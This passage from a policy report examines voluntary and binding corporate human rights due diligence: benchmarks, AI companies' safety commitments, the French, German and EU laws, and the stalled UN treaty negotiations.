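A published document can prove that a company made a promise, and others can use it to hold the company to that promise, but it cannot show whether the company kept it in its factories. A company with decent working conditions will score badly if its annual report is thin, and skilled report writers may earn a company a good score. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found the benchmark useful for measuring awareness and uptake, but said its methods were not designed to give adequate information on actual performance. The World Benchmarking Alliance itself accepts that there is still some way to go before better disclosure benefits the people affected.

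The benchmark's publisher replies that disclosure gives investors, campaigners and governments the means to press for change. As evidence, it reports that companies approached by members of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights improved 15% faster than the rest. Among the fastest improvers, 90% had answered the benchmark's queries at least twice.

Both figures are correlations, and each has other plausible explanations. The benchmark's staff work with the investor network to approach companies that scored zero on due diligence, which have the most room to improve their scores. Answering a query lets a company point the researchers to evidence they had missed, which can raise its score without any change in how it treats people. Companies that answer may also be the ones that already intended to improve. Investor pressure may well work, but testing this would require comparing similar companies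 that investors did and did not approach, and asking their workers whether their treatment had changed.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

*Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, by the World Benchmarking Alliance, reports that 77 of 200 technology companies (38%) have public AI principles. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed the human rights impact of its AI systems, and none disclosed the results of such an assessment. This is partly because the criteria became stricter. In an earlier count, the Alliance found that 184 companies did not disclose how they assess these impacts, which suggests that a few did.

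In 2023 a group of AI companies made safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly done about these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and public information left much of what the companies did uncertain.

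Twenty companies signed further commitments in Seoul in 2024, including a promise to publish a safety framework. Eight had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave low scores to the 12 frameworks it assessed and found the wording too vague to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

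The comparison with the Guiding Principles has limits. Far fewer companies build advanced AI than buy from factories, so outsiders can keep track of most of them. Outsiders can also test a released model, whereas they cannot inspect a locked workshop, though a company can keep its strongest models to itself. Some of the harms could be irreversible, so a later remedy would be of little use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had binding powers over general-purpose AI models, so if companies behave better from now on, it will be hard to tell whether they are doing so to keep their promises or to avoid fines.

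## Attempts to make the principles binding

Ruggie left it to states to turn the Guiding Principles into law, and a few have done so. France, Germany and the European Union have passed due diligence laws that courts or regulators can enforce, but the EU and Germany have been cutting theirs back since 2025. Governments have also been negotiating a treaty in Geneva for twelve years, but they still disagree about which companies it should cover.

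### France's vigilance law

France passed its vigilance law in March 2017, four years after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands. The law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting those of their subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that maps the risks, sets out checks on subsidiaries and regular suppliers, describes measures against serious harm, provides a way to report risks, and tracks the results. These steps largely match the Guiding Principles' process for human rights due diligence.

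No regulator oversees compliance with France's 2017 duty of vigilance law. A union or campaign group that finds a company's vigilance plan inadequate can give the company formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order a better one, with a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can sue for compensation if they can show that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the law described the duties too vaguely to justify punishment.

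La Poste, the French postal company, was the first company a court found in breach. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *La Poste lawsuit (re undocumented workers in subsidiaries, France)*, the union Sud-PTT sued in 2020 after undocumented workers turned out to be swapping papers and badges to work night shifts at a subcontracted depot. The union wanted a better plan, an end to the subcontractor's contract and a €50,000 penalty for each day of delay.

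In December 2023 the Paris court ruled that La Poste's vigilance plan was too general, and that a plan should identify specific risks and where they are likely to occur. The court ordered La Poste to improve its due diligence, whistleblowing and internal checks, but set no financial penalty because the company had already started the work. It also refused to make La Poste publish a list of its subcontractors because it considered the list a trade secret. The Court of Appeal upheld the whole judgment in June 2025, as the law firm Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance"* explains.

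Unions can challenge a vague plan in France, which nobody can do under the Guiding Principles alone. But the case took about five years, and the order covered only the plan, not the night-shift workers' pay or legal status.

### Germany's supply chain act

Germany tried a voluntary approach first. In 2016 the government set a target for half of all companies with more than 500 employees to have due diligence in place by 2020. When it surveyed them that year, only 13% to 17% of those that answered met the standard. Most did not answer, and they had probably done less than those that did. Parliament passed the supply chain act in 2021.

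Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act took effect in 2023 and since 2024 has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. They must analyse the risks at their own sites and at their direct suppliers every year, act on what they find, and run a complaints procedure. They must examine indirect suppliers only if they have concrete signs of abuse. For example, a clothing company would have to examine the factory that makes its shirts, but not a workshop that the factory secretly uses, unless a union or a newspaper reported abuse there.

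Under Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. Companies that receive heavy fines can also lose access to public contracts for up to three years. A breach of the act does not in itself entitle victims to compensation.

These are serious penalties, but the office has few people to apply them. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in August 2026 that the office's supply chain department had filled 83 of its 101 posts, and that only 38 people were working on supply chain checks. Two people were running eight units between them. In an internal letter, the economics ministry, which oversees the office, welcomed the department's staff being used for other work. ZDFheute concludes that the ministry is undermining the act without a vote in parliament.

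The government also wants to change the act itself. The coalition agreed on amendments in September 2025, but parliament had not voted on them by August 2026. In July 2026 the coalition decided to apply the act only to companies large enough to fall under the EU's reduced rules. That would leave about 150 companies covered, according to *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026). The details were still open in November, when *JETZT* (Otten, 2026), an appeal by the environmental group Robin Wood, urged supporters to write to the justice ministry about company liability.

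### The EU directive before and after the cuts

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) required member states to pass laws making due diligence compulsory for large companies, including foreign companies with large sales in the EU. In February 2025, before the directive had applied to any company, the European Commission proposed cutting it back. The cuts became law a year later in *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

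| | 2024 text | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Companies must comply from | 2027 to 2029, depending on size | 26 July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Review of whether measures work | At least every year | At least every five years |
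| Last resort with an abusive supplier | End the relationship | Suspend it |
| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule | National law decides |

The official reasons for the cuts are competitiveness and paperwork. The amending text cites a report on the European economy that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The text also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence. This is a reasonable argument for starting with them, but a company with 3,000 employees can buy from the same factory and press it just as hard on price.

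The remaining companies also have to ask fewer questions. They begin with a "scoping exercise" to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, using only reasonably available information, which as a rule means not asking their suppliers. They then examine the worst areas in depth, but can request information from a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they cannot reasonably get it another way. Under the text, a company that follows all the rules but still misses some abuses faces no penalty. The Guiding Principles also let companies start with the gravest risks, but they rely much more on talking to the people affected.

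The change to liability may matter most for remedy. Suppose a seamstress in Bangladesh is injured because a European clothing company ignored a danger that it should have dealt with. Under the 2024 text, every member state would have had to let her claim compensation if the company's negligence had caused her injury. Member states would also have had to apply that rule even where Bangladeshi law would otherwise govern the case, as local law usually does when an injury happens abroad. The amendments removed both requirements. If a national court holds the company liable for breaching its due diligence duties, she must still receive full compensation, but whether it can be held liable depends on the member state's law.

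The directive now also limits how far national laws can go beyond it. Governments may not impose different general duties on the core steps, such as identifying harm, acting on it and handling complaints, although they can still regulate particular products or situations more strictly. The directive states that it is no reason to lower existing protection, but the amendments allow governments to narrow the scope of their older due diligence laws to match it. Germany's coalition plans to do this. By July 2031 the Commission must report on, among other things, whether the directive should again cover companies with more than 1,000 employees.

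### Does a law change more than guidance?

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores companies mainly on what they publish, provides the most direct comparison. In its data for 2018 to 2023, 29% of companies from countries with due diligence laws reported acting on their most serious supply chain risks, up 11 percentage points. The share among companies from other countries fell to 14%. In the 2026 round, US companies averaged 34.1 out of 100 on due diligence, while companies from five European countries averaged 51.8.

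The rise is better evidence than the difference in levels, because countries that pass such laws may already have had stronger unions and more careful companies. But the rise is based on few companies. The figure for the whole sample was 16%, which implies that only about one company in eight came from a country with a law. If the calculation covers all 244 companies, about 30 came from such countries, and a rise of 11 points amounts to three or four companies.

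The laws also affect the measurement. France requires companies to publish their vigilance plans, so a French company may score higher simply because it now has to write down what it was already doing. Germany's act applied only from 2023, after most of the period had passed, although companies may have prepared early. US companies with large sales in Europe will also fall under the EU directive, which further complicates the 2026 comparison.

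Japanese companies are the main counter-example. They more than doubled their implementation of the requirements over the same rounds without a due diligence law. The benchmark credits non-binding guidelines that the Japanese government issued in September 2022. That explanation is doubtful for at least the carmakers, which were last assessed that same year and had almost no time to respond. Japanese companies also started from a low level and sell to customers in Europe and the United States who ask about human rights. Still, the improvement shows that companies can raise their scores a good deal without a legal duty at home.

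A stronger test would use the size thresholds in the laws. Researchers could compare suppliers to French companies just above 5,000 employees with suppliers to companies just below, and ask the suppliers' workers about pay, safety and freedom to leave, both before and after the law took effect.

On present evidence, a law probably does more than guidance to make companies carry out and report due diligence. The German survey supports this, since most companies ignored the government's request even though it had said it might turn the request into a law. There is much less evidence that workers are better off as a result.

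### Twelve years of treaty talks

A due diligence law applies only to companies with some link to the country that passed it. In 2014 Ecuador and South Africa proposed that the UN Human Rights Council negotiate a binding treaty for transnational companies. The Council adopted their proposal as resolution 26/9 by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China, India and Russia voted for it, while the United States, Japan and every EU member on the Council voted against.

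The next day the Council adopted a rival resolution, 26/22, which extended the mandate of the UN Working Group that promotes the voluntary Guiding Principles and asked the UN human rights office to study how victims could get better remedies. This resolution passed by consensus, whereas fewer than half of the Council's 47 members had supported creating a new, binding text.

Ecuador has chaired the treaty talks from the start. It published a list of possible elements in 2017, a full draft in 2018, a revision in each of the next three years, and an "updated draft" in 2023. Unlike the 2003 Norms, the treaty drafts put the duties on states, which would have to require due diligence by law, hold companies liable for abuses and help victims reach a court.

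The treaty process has also had practical difficulties. Global Policy Forum reports that the tenth session was postponed to December 2024 because of a changeover on Ecuador's side, despite protests from civil society groups. In 2025 the organisers cancelled a planned consultation for lack of money, according to ISHR's *Transnational corporations treaty must prioritise people and planet over corporate interests*.

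The eleventh session, in October 2025, went better. CIDSE, a network of Catholic development agencies, counts 63 participating states in its *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) and calls the session a significant advance. According to ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, delegates negotiated Articles 12 to 24 and discussed 13 passages that the chair had reworded in Articles 4 to 11. The chair hoped to finish within two years, and the states approved his recommendations unanimously.

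Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* reports that only 35 states attended a consultation on the preamble and definitions in May 2026, and that they remained divided. Van Rinsum (2026) reports in *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft* that the twelfth session, held from 12 to 16 October 2026, settled only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February 2027. By October, the Gulf states were also trying to keep environmental rules out of the text.

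### What the governments disagree about

The oldest dispute is about which companies a treaty should cover. A footnote to resolution 26/9 leaves out local businesses registered under domestic law. Supporters of this limit say national courts can already deal with a local firm, whereas a multinational can move money and responsibility between subsidiaries in different countries. The EU and others want to cover every company, as the Guiding Principles do. The footnote is a problem in a case like Rana Plaza, because a treaty that followed it would cover the foreign brands but not the local factory owners who sent people to work in an unsafe building. Drafts since 2019 have covered all companies, but some governments still object.

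Governments also disagree about when a company should be liable for harm done by another. Under the 2021 draft, a parent company or buyer would have been liable for failing to prevent abuse by another business if it controlled or supervised that business or should have foreseen the risk. Campaigners want such a rule because a parent company can otherwise keep a subsidiary's profits and leave it with the liability. Business groups reply that a buyer may have thousands of suppliers and little control over most of them. They add that if liability is too broad, companies may leave poor countries, taking jobs with them.

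The dispute over jurisdiction is about which country's courts can hear a case. The drafts would let victims sue where the harm happened or where the company is based, and in some circumstances elsewhere. They would also stop courts from turning a case away merely because another country's courts seem more convenient. In the 2023 negotiations, the United States accepted that victims needed better access to justice but considered the jurisdiction rules too broad and much of the text unclear or too prescriptive. It wanted a text that built on the Guiding Principles and had wide support.

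### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty can point to the Cambodian sugar evictions, where the land, the court and some of the evidence were in three different countries. A treaty could oblige those countries to share evidence and enforce each other's judgments, which no national due diligence law can do. It would also make due diligence laws harder to repeal. *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (Uribe Terán, 2026) argues that the weakening of the EU and German laws has made a treaty more necessary, and that gaps in accountability once seen as a problem for the global South now affect richer countries too.

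Ruggie preferred narrower international agreements to a single treaty on business and human rights, for example on the gravest abuses, where states already agree on what the law forbids. The field covers labour, land, privacy, policing, investment and much else, so he expected that a text broad enough to cover all of it would be too abstract to be much use in court. He also worried that governments might use long negotiations as an excuse to do nothing. So far, that worry has proved only partly right. France passed its law and the EU its directive while the talks were under way, and the later cuts had domestic causes.

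The EU's best argument is that a treaty needs to include the countries where large companies are based, because otherwise victims cannot use it to sue a parent company in its home courts. Yet the EU has had no formal negotiating mandate for most of the process, and it has just weakened the law it could have offered as a model. Business organisations such as the International Chamber of Commerce argue for building on the Guiding Principles, which companies already know, and for better enforcement of national law in the countries where abuses happen. Campaigners quoted by Friends of the Earth Europe call the presence of these organisations at the talks "an obscene conflict of interest". But companies would have to do what the treaty requires, so there is a case for hearing their objections before states sign it.

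Talks on a binding treaty are continuing, with 63 states taking part in 2025 and a new draft due within months. The central disputes are closer to stalling, since governments are still arguing over which companies to cover, as they were in 2014. The chair's aim of finishing by late 2027 looks optimistic, because a full week of talks in October 2026 produced only a timetable. The United States has also withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, which makes it less likely to join any treaty. If it stays out, the treaty could not oblige an American court to hear a claim against an American company.
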